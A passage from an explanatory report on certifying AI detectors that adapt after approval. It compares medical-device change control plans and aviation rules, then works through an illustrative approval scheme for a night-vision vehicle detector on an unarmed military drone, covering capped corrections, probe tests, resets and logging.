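2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

In a hypothetical example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners if the retrained version still finds at least 95% of bleeds and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy scans in a reserved test set. The manufacturer could not release a version under the plan if it found 96% of bleeds but cleared only 88% of healthy scans. Training the program to look for tumours would go beyond the plan and need a new submission.

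The guidance also allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but the changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to check. In 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a change control plan.

An army could copy the structure of medical-device approval more easily than it could gather the evidence. Hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis later, which gives the manufacturer labels for the next test, but a drone crew may never learn what was under the trees. An enemy may also try to deceive the detector, a problem that medical software doesn't face from patients.

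### Aircraft and learning in flight

Aviation regulators are more cautious. They normally certify an identified version of the software, and developers have to analyse the effect of any later change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish training before use and excludes those that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, and treats the safety of each as a different problem.

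Researchers have nevertheless flown adaptive systems. In the mid-2000s NASA tested a modified F-15 with a neural network in its flight controls that learned in the air to compensate for simulated damage. Software limited the network's commands, and the pilot could return to conventional controls. These safeguards resemble a capped adapter and a frozen copy of a detector. However, a flight controller can measure its error directly, by comparing the aircraft's actual motion with the intended motion many times a second, while a detector that misses a truck receives no signal that it made an error.

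### A worked approval for a night adapter

This example, with illustrative figures, applies these ideas to an unarmed drone that points out possible vehicles to an operator. The detector is a fixed network with small added modules like those in BufferTTA. Its approval covers flights at 100 to 300 metres on clear or lightly hazy nights.

Only the parameters of the added modules may change. The original weights and normalisation statistics stay fixed, so switching the modules off restores exactly the detector that testers approved.

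**Size of the change.** The software limits each module's correction to a tenth of the strength of the original features:

corrected features = f + a · min(1, 0.1 · ‖f‖ / ‖a‖)

Here f is the vector of original features, a is the module's correction, and the double bars mean length. If f has length 20 and a has length 5, the factor is 0.1 · 20 / 5 = 0.4, so the correction shrinks to length 2. The limit holds whatever the module has learned, because the software applies it to every frame.

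Even so, it gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the detector's final step multiplies these features by a weight vector of length 1.5 to get a score for "truck". A correction of length 2 can change that score by up to 1.5 · 2 = 3. A score of 1, which means 73% confidence, could therefore fall to −2, or 12%, and the truck would disappear from the screen. Corrections in earlier layers could have even larger effects. Approval therefore has to include tests of what the detector finds.

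The modules may train only on frames from the drone's own camera, taken over friendly territory at one frame a second for ten minutes, which gives 600 images. The software freezes the modules before the drone crosses the front. This limits an enemy's ability to influence what they learn and leaves one fixed set of weights to test.

After freezing the modules, the drone runs a probe test, in which the adapted detector processes 300 stored, labelled night images it has never trained on. This takes about 11 seconds at 37 milliseconds per image, the speed in the earlier Jetson example. The software compares the results with the original detector's for each class, to catch losses on rare classes such as ambulances.

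If the adapted detector finds all 29 independent examples of ambulances in the probe, testers can be 95% confident that it finds more than 90% of ambulances in similar images. But a detector that truly finds 95% of them would pass this test only 23% of the time. A test with 76 examples that allows up to three misses gives the same confidence, and that detector would pass it 47% of the time. A stricter standard for rare classes therefore requires many more images of them. Otherwise, the crew will often have to fly without adaptation.

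Stored images also cannot test the detector in current weather, so the drone flies over 12 of the army's own vehicles, parked at known positions, and must find at least eight. A detector that finds 80% of vehicles passes 93% of the time, but one that has dropped to 50% still passes 19% of the time, so this check catches severe failures better than moderate ones.

The software resets the detector by switching the modules off after every flight, and also if either check fails, the weather leaves the approved range, or the drone loses track of its position during training. The operator's screen shows whether the adapted or the original detector is running.

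The drone logs the 600 images, the final module weights, the probe results and every reset. If the modules have 500,000 weights of four bytes each, one copy takes up 2 megabytes. Saving the weights matters because GPU calculations can differ slightly between runs, so retraining on the same images might not reproduce them exactly. The log needs encryption in case the drone crashes behind enemy lines.

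The approval ends if developers replace the original detector, change the camera or add a class.

### Which of these conditions current methods can meet

| Condition | Current position |
|---|---|
| Change only small modules | Possible now; several published methods do it |
| Limit the size of corrections | Easy to program, but developers would have to find a useful limit by experiment |
| Train for ten minutes over friendly ground | Possible, but 600 images may be too few |
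| Test on stored images | Possible now, if the force has enough labelled pictures of rare vehicles |
| Check accuracy in tonight's weather | Only roughly, with parked vehicles |
| Notice when the weather leaves the approved range | Partly; existing triggers can be late or give false alarms |
| Return to the approved detector | Possible now, and exact |
| Reconstruct what happened | Possible now, if the drone or its data survives |

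The 600-image limit may be the hardest condition to reconcile with a useful gain, since the classifier tests by Danilowski and colleagues suggest that a large gain can take thousands of images. Developers could reduce the problem by training the modules on data from earlier nights and making only small corrections during the flight. The system would then be closer to frequently released software with some local adjustment.

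An approving body would also need evidence that the adapter is worth its risks. Without public test results for unlit military vehicles, the force would have to run its own trials, comparing the adapter with the original detector on the same flight routes. If the adapter found only one or two more vehicles in a hundred, the parked vehicles, probe images and logs would be hard to justify.

The same approval would not cover a detector that continued to learn beyond the front. Its weights would change after the probe test, in places where the army has no parked vehicles and the opponent can influence what the camera sees. Repeating the probe after each update would take 11 seconds and would still use stored images. Resetting the detector after every frame, as VLOD-TTA does, would prevent errors from accumulating, but testers would need to show that no single unfamiliar image could cause a serious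 error, even within the permitted change. Current methods cannot show this for large networks in uncontrolled scenes.
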